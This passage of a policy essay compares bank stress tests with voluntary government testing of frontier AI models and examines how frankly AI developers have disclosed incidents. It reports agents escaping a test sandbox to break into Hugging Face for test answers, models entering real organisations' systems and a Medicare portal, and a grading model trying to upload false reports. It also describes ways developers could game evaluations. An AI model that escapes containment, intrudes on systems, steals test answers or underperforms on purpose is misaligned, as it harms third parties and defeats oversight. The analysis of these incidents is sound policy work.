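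The banks cut back mainly on checking. Most did not apply their full controls and reported that they had no time for a full internal audit. The few controls they added mostly concerned compliance with the Federal Reserve's instructions. This makes sense for a bank with nothing at stake. It can learn about its own loans by modelling a hurricane, but having a second team check the arithmetic mostly protects it from the consequences of a wrong figure, and this exercise had none. An exercise without consequences may therefore produce interesting analysis but unreliable numbers.

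Methods differed so much that the Federal Reserve generally left one bank's disaster estimates out of its published averages. Some banks used commercial models that simulate thousands of hurricanes, while others adapted the paths of historical storms. Some modelled flood damage and added an allowance for wind. Most banks filled gaps in their building data with typical values for the region or the whole country.

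For loans to companies, the banks estimated that strict climate policy would raise the average chance of default by about 0.3 percentage points. When two or more banks had lent to the same company, their estimates of the peak effect differed by more than one percentage point, far more than that average effect, for over a fifth of the loans, and by more than five points for almost 6%. Several banks assumed that some industries would feel no effect, which could produce a large gap with any bank that had modelled those industries. That assumption saves work and lowers the estimated losses, so it is consistent with both low effort and concealment. A bank might also have had good reason to think that a software company, for example, would be unaffected.

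The Federal Reserve did not rank the banks or publish a judgement on each, so the public account of their difficulties comes largely from what they chose to report. The banks said they planned to buy better data and rely less on outside models. They will permanently keep some of the working groups they set up for the pilot and disband others, which suggests that part of the new capacity existed only for the exercise.

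### A test that fixed the loss in advance

In its 2026 stress test, the ECB reversed the usual procedure by giving 110 banks a loss and asking them to devise the events that would cause it. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* reports that each bank had to construct a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, for example from 15% to 12%. Banks mentioned wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and interruptions to energy supplies, and about a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East.

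This design prevents a bank from improving its result by projecting a smaller loss. The stakes were also limited. The ECB ruled out any change to Pillar 2 guidance, but deficiencies in a bank's work could count against it in the SREP and so affect its binding Pillar 2 requirement. The test replaced a similar simulation that banks would otherwise have had to produce that year for their internal capital planning, so staff did not have to neglect one exercise to work on the other.

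The ECB judged the submissions more favourably than those of 2022. Most banks translated their crisis into losses in an economically meaningful way, and about a fifth chose a larger fall in capital than the minimum. Some work was still "rather rudimentary", and some banks' simulations had no clear connection with the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble.

Several banks still made favourable projections in the parts of the exercise that the ECB had not prescribed. Some projected no meaningful strain on their cash and other liquid assets, even though their capital had fallen sharply. In past crises, banks that lost capital often had trouble borrowing as well. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it might have to pay out in a thirty-day crisis, fell only from 186% to 163%, against a minimum of 100%. Some banks also assumed that their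 lending would keep growing at an optimistic rate.

Many of the banks' rescue plans depended on other banks not doing the same thing. To repair the damage, 59% of banks would suspend or cut dividends and 40% would sell loans or other assets, according to their responses. The ECB noted that assets are harder to sell when many banks are selling at once, and found that some banks had assumed optimistic sale prices.

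These errors mostly favour the banks, so they are more consistent with gaming than most of the errors in the climate exercises. But a team planning only for its own bank could easily overlook what other banks would do, without meaning to mislead anyone. The ECB also found mistakes that brought no obvious advantage, such as loan losses that moved in the wrong direction when the economy weakened. A bank that understated its loan losses still had to reach the same total fall in capital, so it had to make up the difference with other losses.

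Some banks reported that only an extremely severe crisis would make them lose three percentage points of capital. The ECB noted that these banks may be unusually safe, or that their models may react too weakly to bad news, and said the second would be a cause for concern. Fixing the loss in advance still leaves low estimates of risk hard to interpret, because a bank with an insensitive model now reports an implausibly severe crisis instead of a small loss.

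Banks' submissions were better in 2026 than in 2022, perhaps partly because the task was more familiar, as banks have modelled recessions and interest rates for decades. But the ECB had also attached some stakes to the quality of the work and made the test part of banks' normal planning, and any of these changes could have helped.

### Firms that the supervisor cannot compel

The Bank of England is running an exploratory exercise that includes firms outside its authority. According to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, it launched the exercise, the second of its kind, in December 2025 to examine private markets, in which investment funds buy companies or lend to them directly. The Bank wants to find out how banks and funds would behave in a downturn, and whether their reactions would make the downturn worse for everyone else.

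The Bank of England announced in June that participants had received a scenario with a severe global recession over five years (*Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026). More than 40 firms are taking part, and in the scenario share prices fall by 35% and inflation reaches 7%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026).

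The Bank of England does not regulate private equity firms or investment funds, so it cannot make them take part in its private markets stress test, as PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test* notes. Apollo, Blackstone, Carlyle and others agreed to take part anyway.

There is no verdict yet on the quality of their submissions. The Bank of England plans to publish its final report in early 2027, with findings for the whole system and, where relevant, for each sector. If the Bank comments separately on the work of banks and funds, readers will be able to compare the banks, which answer to it every year, with the funds, which volunteered and do not. The comparison will need care because the funds that agreed to take part may be those with the best records.

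### The comparison that would separate the explanations

None of these exercises gave the same banks the same task with and without stakes. A supervisor could compare the two conditions by randomly assigning banks to three groups with the same scenario and deadline. It would tell the first group that the results would affect their capital and promise the second that the results would not. The third group would submit anonymously through an independent body.

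The supervisor would also need to know what losses each bank found before the bank decided what to submit. Suppose a bank with stakes finds losses of £600 million and submits half of them, while a similar bank without stakes finds £300 million and submits them all. A supervisor that saw only the two submissions of £300 million would conclude that stakes made no difference. An independent auditor could prevent this mistake by keeping a record of every model run. With that record, the three explanations predict different results.

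| Main reason for weak submissions without stakes | Effect of adding stakes | Effect of removing names |
|---|---|---|
| Banks distrust the promise and conceal losses | They submit no more of what they find, and perhaps less | They submit more of what they find |
| Banks make little effort | They find more | They find no more, and perhaps less |
| The methods are too new | They find about the same | They find about the same |

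Banks that chose not to look for losses would have no model runs to record. But if banks began to find more losses once their names were removed, that would suggest fear of the consequences had stopped them from looking before.

A trial of this kind needs many banks, because their estimates vary widely for other reasons. Suppose estimates typically differ from the average by a factor of two. If a supervisor divided 104 banks into two equal groups, a difference of less than about 30% between the groups could easily be due to chance. With six banks, the difference would have to be roughly threefold before chance became an unlikely explanation. The ECB could run a useful trial, but the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve would struggle because their climate exercises include so few banks.

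A supervisor could instead compare each bank with itself by asking for losses from hurricanes in two similar regions and tossing a coin to decide which region's result would count towards capital. Differences in method between banks would then matter much less. But a bank would probably use one model for both regions, so the trial might miss any effort or gaming that went into building that model.

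Supervisors may also find it hard to defend setting capital requirements by lottery. They could more easily vary the strength of the guarantee or the way they describe the exercise, as the Dutch markets authority did when it sent firms strict or friendly letters.

The Federal Reserve already holds data for a rougher comparison. Large American banks regularly report a default estimate for each loan, using the approach that feeds into their capital calculations. If a bank used a different approach in the climate pilot, the Federal Reserve required it to recalculate its estimates for the end of 2022 with that approach, before adding the effects of any hurricane. Each such bank therefore produced two estimates for the same loan on the same date, only one of them made with the approach that affects capital. If banks understate default risk in their ordinary estimates, the pilot estimates should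 be higher, especially at the banks with the least capital to spare. The Federal Reserve used the recalculated estimates only as a starting point for measuring the damage from the disasters. A full comparison would cover at most six banks, and a gap between the two estimates might come from the change in method rather than the change in stakes.

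## What AI developers stand to gain or lose in voluntary government testing

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also let governments test their products though no law requires it. In the United States they take part by agreement, as six large banks did in the Federal Reserve's climate pilot. The Federal Reserve promised that its pilot would have no supervisory implications, but the published terms for AI testing contain no similar promise, and developers have a good deal to gain or lose.

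### What developers have agreed to

The main American tester is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave it access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

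In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Many were pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's capabilities or safeguards before its public release. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, such as one to break into a company's network. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around them. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

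President Trump added a second route for voluntary testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. By the order's own terms, its testing section does not authorise a compulsory licence.

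In August, officials finished a framework containing the details of the voluntary tests. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not specify the metrics or how the government would report results. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown it to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers.

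Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the first result as 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November the administration had declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. The framework may contain a promise about how officials will use test results, but a small developer that has never seen the text cannot rely on that promise, and outsiders cannot check whether the government keeps it.

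Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. In October it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, so it should depend less on a developer's engineers to get a difficult test working.

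### Release dates

The disclaimer in the executive order covers only the section on testing. The government has other powers over AI models, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI announced it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.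 It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave the authorities their details.

In July, Hess (2026) still considered it an open question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the framework was truly voluntary. A developer that has seen the government cut off a rival's access to its customers will feel pressure to agree to that government's requests.

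It is less clear that test results led to any of this. UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* points out that the American government was among the testers during Fable 5's months of closed testing, yet did not act until days after the public launch. The tests may not have alarmed anyone, or officials may have held on to the findings until they wanted to use them. The motive may also have been partly political, since Anthropic had clashed with the administration in February by refusing to remove safeguards around mass domestic surveillance. A developer deciding how frank to be has to allow for all of these possibilities.

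The threat of such a directive can even be a reason to take part, because the government can also act against a model it has never tested. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a one-in-five chance that a new model has a hacking ability that officials would act on. If the developer skips the test, officials have a 60% chance of discovering the ability after launch, when cutting off paying customers would cost the developer $500 million. If it takes the test, they have a 90% chance of discovering the ability before launch, when holding the model back would cost $200 million. On average, the developer loses $60 million by skipping the test (0.2 × 0.6 × $500 million) and $36 million by taking it (0.2 × 0.9 × $200 million), so it does better to take the test. Skipping becomes the better choice if holding the model back would cost more than about $333 million, as it might for a company whose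 rivals are about to release something similar.

The 30-day window need not cause delay, because a developer can hand over a model while finishing its own checks. Officials may then test a version that differs from the one the developer sells.

### Secrets

A frontier model would be more useful to a thief than a bank's estimate of its flood losses. The model is one of its developer's most valuable assets, and a copy without safeguards would also be more dangerous if misused than the version sold to the public.

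The executive order calls for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality and intellectual property. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned developers that these terms had yet to be negotiated and that they should study them before opting in. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. It also says that participants may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.

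Fear of leaks can make a developer hold back even if it believes that officials will never use the results against it. Better security would help, and so would letting testers use the model on the developer's own computers, although the developer could then watch what they tried.

### Government as a customer

The government that tests these models also wants to use them. In a 5 June memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service describes the memorandum as a companion to the testing order.

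A possible contract gives a developer a reason to send good engineers to a test and make sure the model performs well, but a weaker reason to be frank. The memorandum also requires that the AI systems these agencies adopt be reliable and controllable, so a developer that reports that its model tends to ignore instructions may lose the sale.

Early access gives developers another commercial stake. Trusted partners get a new model before their competitors do, which Ropes & Gray expects to have significant competitive effects. The government has published no criteria for choosing these partners, so a developer that wants its best customers chosen has a reason to keep officials happy but does not know what would please them.

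Ropes & Gray also suggests that companies that sit out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation, particularly if their rivals take part. But the public can see very little beyond who has signed. The early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports. A developer so gets most of the public credit by signing up, however much effort it then puts into testing.

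### Who sees the results

CAISI tests models but cannot stop a release. Its role once looked a little like NASA's in American aviation, because both were separate from the officials who impose penalties.

That separation now looks weaker. Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former government officials in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the centre might gain prominence and money. What a developer's engineers tell CAISI may now reach the people who decide on export controls and contracts. A company on good terms with the White House may welcome that, while one that has quarrelled with it may become more guarded.

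A developer also cannot count on dealing with the same people for long. One CAISI director took the job in April and lost it within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. A developer today could not rely much on a verbal assurance from any of them.

The NSA both sets the threshold for hacking tests and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that publicly funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from developers and already have secure facilities. The proposal mainly concerns accuracy, but a developer's staff might also tell more to an assessor that doesn't buy the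 company's products and can't block its releases.

### Laws still to come

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

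The accord's terms are already becoming more specific. On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Writing about the executive order in June, Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard of care, meaning what a court expects of a careful company.

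*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary tests are already close to being tests that developers must pass before release.

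The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. A developer that shows CAISI a model's worst behaviour today could therefore later have CAISI as its regulator. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so old test records might appear in lawsuits.

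Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. At the 10% discount rate used earlier for banks, a cost 18 months away counts for about 87% of its value, so the delay reduces the stakes only slightly. Doubt about whether Congress will pass anything reduces them much more. Only one of the three, the SAFE AI Act, has support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer.

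The ratchet effect could be strong here because there are so few developers. CAISI has agreements with only five. In the earlier example, averaging could mask the result of each of the seven banks, but legislators do not average results, so one developer's alarming result might be enough to change a bill.

Silence does not reliably prevent regulation, though. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Secrecy can strengthen the case for regulation by suggesting that voluntary testing doesn't work, just as candour can by providing evidence that models are dangerous.

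Developers can also try to shape the law directly. Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. A company that expects to influence the rules by lobbying may have less need to slant its test results.

No promise by CAISI could bind the states. California proposed measures in November including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

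### Powers that do not depend on agreement

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale in the EU, all without the developer's consent. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

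The Commission can impose these fines for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. A developer in the EU therefore risks a fine for how it responds to an evaluation as well as for what the evaluation finds. In the US, as far as the published terms show, a developer can decline a request for an unprotected model and lose only goodwill.

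The European Commission's powers also make American tests riskier for developers. If an engineer writes a memo for CAISI explaining how to get dangerous chemistry advice out of a model, the Commission might later ask the developer for its documents on that risk, and the developer could no longer truthfully say it had none. The same problem discouraged American polluters from inspecting their own plants. CAISI cannot remove it, because the request would come from another authority.

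### What a developer submits

CAISI and the NSA test the model itself, so a developer cannot simply report a lower number, as a bank can. The developer provides access to the model, documents about it and help from the staff who know it best.

A developer can determine a test's result without making a false statement, by choosing which version of its model to supply. A version with its safeguards in place may refuse most hacking tasks, so the tester learns how well the safeguards work but little about what the model could do without them. If the developer supplies a version from a month before release and keeps training it, the version it sells may be considerably more capable than the one tested.

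A test result also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may need to phrase the task well, connect the model to suitable software, give it more time or let it try more than once. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester who stops after one attempt will badly underestimate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying.

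The terms used for banks also apply to AI developers, with some changes. A developer lacks candour if its engineers know that a particular tool doubles the model's success rate and do not mention it. It makes little effort if it sends CAISI a login but does not answer its emails. It chooses ignorance if it never tries the model on dangerous tasks, so that it has nothing to report. It games the test if it trains the model to do badly on the tasks it expects officials to set. A low score alone, like a bank's low loss estimate, does not show which of these has happened.

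CAISI's small budget makes it more dependent on such help. If it spent its entire $10 million on twenty evaluations a year, it would have $500,000 for each and nothing left for its other work. A developer's own team may have spent months learning how to get the best performance from the model being tested.

Direct testing still has a large advantage over exercises like the CBES, in which each bank used its own method. CAISI can set every model the same tasks, record each attempt and repeat any test that produces a surprising result, as long as the developer continues to allow access.

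### Which way a developer would game a test

AI developers have less consistent preferences than banks, because a high capability score can attract customers and alarm officials at the same time.

| What the test measures | What customers want | What alarms officials | How a developer may want to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | High skill | High skill, if it carries over to hacking | Strong |
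| Hacking | High skill, for those who defend networks | High skill | Strong or weak, depending on its customers and the threshold |
| Safeguards | Few successful attacks, but also few needless refusals | Many successful attacks | Safe |
| Unintended actions, such as entering other companies' systems | None | Any | Safe |

Developers' incentives are hardest to predict on hacking tests. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each extra point on such a test brings a developer $5 million from customers who want to find flaws in their own software. A model that scores 70 or more becomes a covered frontier model, which costs the developer $60 million in delay. If a developer lowered its model's score from 74 to 69, it would lose $25 million in sales but avoid the $60 million, so it wants the lower score. Lowering a score from 90 to 69 would lose $105 million in sales, so the developer of that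 model wants the full score. A developer whose model can score only 65 would like it to look slightly better than it is. The same test therefore gives one developer a reason to understate its model's ability and another a reason to exaggerate, so a supervisor could not correct the results by adding a fixed amount to each score.

Because the real threshold is classified, a developer cannot easily aim just below it. Ropes & Gray treats this secrecy as a drawback for developers, who may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. Secrecy may become less effective against gaming over time, because the framework lets developers ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. A company that asks about several models, and tests them all privately on similar tasks, could gradually work out the threshold.

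The example also assumes that customers and officials see the same score. If the NSA keeps its results secret, a developer can advertise the model with its own test results and let it do badly on the government's tests. Officials should therefore compare the two sets of results. If a model advertised as an outstanding programmer fails simple hacking tasks, they should test it again with more attempts and better tools.

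## How open and how thorough AI developers have been

Developers promised early testing some time before they gave governments much access to do it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies, including one to make sure products were safe before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. In November 2023, several developers also agreed to let governments test new models before release, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute such access, although the institute did test a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June.

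The slow start fits the claim about effort, because the pledges carried no penalty. But it is weak evidence, because the institute was only a few months old and may not have been ready to test much.

### Candour

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and the British institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to watch for dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off some defences, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could examine others separately.

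Anthropic gave testers a similar range of material. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received unprotected models, descriptions of how the safeguards worked, the scores that the company's filters gave each request, and details of vulnerabilities it had already documented. The vulnerability details are the most direct evidence of candour in either account, because Anthropic was reporting flaws it knew about rather than only letting testers look for them, though outsiders cannot tell whether it reported them all.

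The British government's AI Security Institute confirms the companies' account in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, saying that both gave it in-depth access, including to tools and safeguard details that they do not make public.

In testing, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The British institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic gives no total, but says that one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking a single attack.

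The number of flaws is weak evidence of candour, since OpenAI apparently did not know about the two that CAISI found. The material that the companies handed over is better evidence, and it gives the claim of candour moderate support. Neither institute could fine a developer or stop a release, yet both received things that a developer would normally guard closely. But a developer wants to hear about holes in its safeguards, because criminals may otherwise find them first. A harder test of candour would be whether a developer volunteered that a new model was much better at hacking than officials realised, when saying so might delay the launch. Both companies also wrote publicly about most of the flaws after dealing with them, when admitting them carried little risk.

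OpenAI came closer to that harder test a year later, when it reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its new flagship model, had become substantially less useful for spotting misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Developers rely on this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and outsiders would have had trouble measuring the decline themselves.

The clearest evidence about candour under pressure comes from July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's database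 to get the test answers.

Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time its team and OpenAI's connected. OpenAI was explaining a breach the public already knew about, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Its later updates are better evidence of candour. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It could probably have told those services privately and said nothing in public.

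OpenAI's frankness drew scrutiny. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited that update when they wrote to the company with questions about its security. Fifteen states demanded that evidence about the hack be kept, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. The claim about candour rests on this incentive.

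Anthropic's disclosure is harder to attribute to outside pressure, because nobody else seems to have known what had happened. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of other organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July, sent notifications on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

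The account includes some unflattering details. One of the models recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and it carried on every time. Anthropic also had reasons to publish that had little to do with honesty. Its incidents were less dramatic than its rival's, and the account discusses the differences at some length, describing Anthropic's case as closer to an operational failure than a failure to train the model well. An admission also does less damage a week after a competitor has made a worse one. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that a developer can be frank when it has a lot to lose, so candour does not depend entirely on a promise of no consequences.

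OpenAI was less forthcoming about another episode. Its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and the company confirmed this in September only after outside researchers had published the story. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described. A spokesperson also said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

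In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face breach, partly because computers on its network visited the site just before the posts stopped. He also says the company excluded the episode from what METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations reviewing the breach, could investigate. Keeping something from reviewers is worse than keeping it from the public, because the public knows it isn't told everything. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of the company, though, and the visits show only that someone there had found the site.

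OpenAI's silence fits the candour claim well, since it came when the company was under the most scrutiny. Staffing may also explain it, since the people who would have written up the wiki were probably the ones working on Hugging Face.

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI began to disclose much more. It released the first six reports under a new disclosure framework on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total had reached 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI labelled two of the latest four as critical. In one, an agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, while questioning several times in its reasoning whether this was ethical.

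Higher stakes seem to have led OpenAI to disclose more, contrary to the candour claim, probably because the kind of risk had changed. In July the main risk was how people would react to its agents' behaviour, but by September OpenAI also risked someone else revealing the next incident first. Denmark's aviation law created a similar incentive by protecting the content of reports and punishing people who failed to file them.

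### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents entered an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of this until September. Emails that a minister later released to parliament show what took up most of the time before then.

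Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Its staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

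Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI found the breach, and at least another 29 before it told anyone in the Australian government. Only the second delay is evidence about candour. The email was reasonably frank. It explained that an OpenAI model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing with evidence. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, when it could have alerted the government faster by telephone.

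This modestly supports the candour claim. OpenAI had a lot to lose, and it was slow. But a month is not unusually long to spend verifying one incident among billions of records, and the company did eventually report something the agency had not noticed.

Other incidents also involved two separate delays.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Developer found it | First known report outside the company |
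|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI model makes a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| OpenAI grading model tries to upload false reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

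In each of the first three cases, the developer took, or may well have taken, longer to find the incident than to report it. This matters for policy because a promise of leniency can directly shorten only the delay in reporting. OpenAI found and reported the October incident more quickly, which may reflect the closer monitoring it had introduced by then, though a single case could also be luck.

### What the law required

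If the law had compelled these disclosures, they would be poor evidence of voluntary candour. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

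Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside all four conditions. The breach injured nobody, and it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or just used every means available. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because stealing the answers to a test is far from a catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reaches the same conclusion more simply, on the grounds that the Californian law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more careful, because that exclusion might not have applied. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.

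OpenAI's position is weaker in Europe. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category neatly. The Hugging Face breach looks much closer to a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports go to officials, not the public, so OpenAI may have told the European Commission things that nobody else has seen.

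Australia's duty to report breaches was still only a plan. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that laws from 2027 might make reporting compulsory. In November the government said a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that did not notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the EU's deadlines also run from when the company becomes aware of it. If a 15-day rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have affected the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery penalises developers for staying silent about incidents they know of, but not for failing to look for them, so on its own it gives them slightly more reason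 not to look.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company may have changed its mind, but it already publishes its incidents and may also want its competitors to have to do the same.

### Effort

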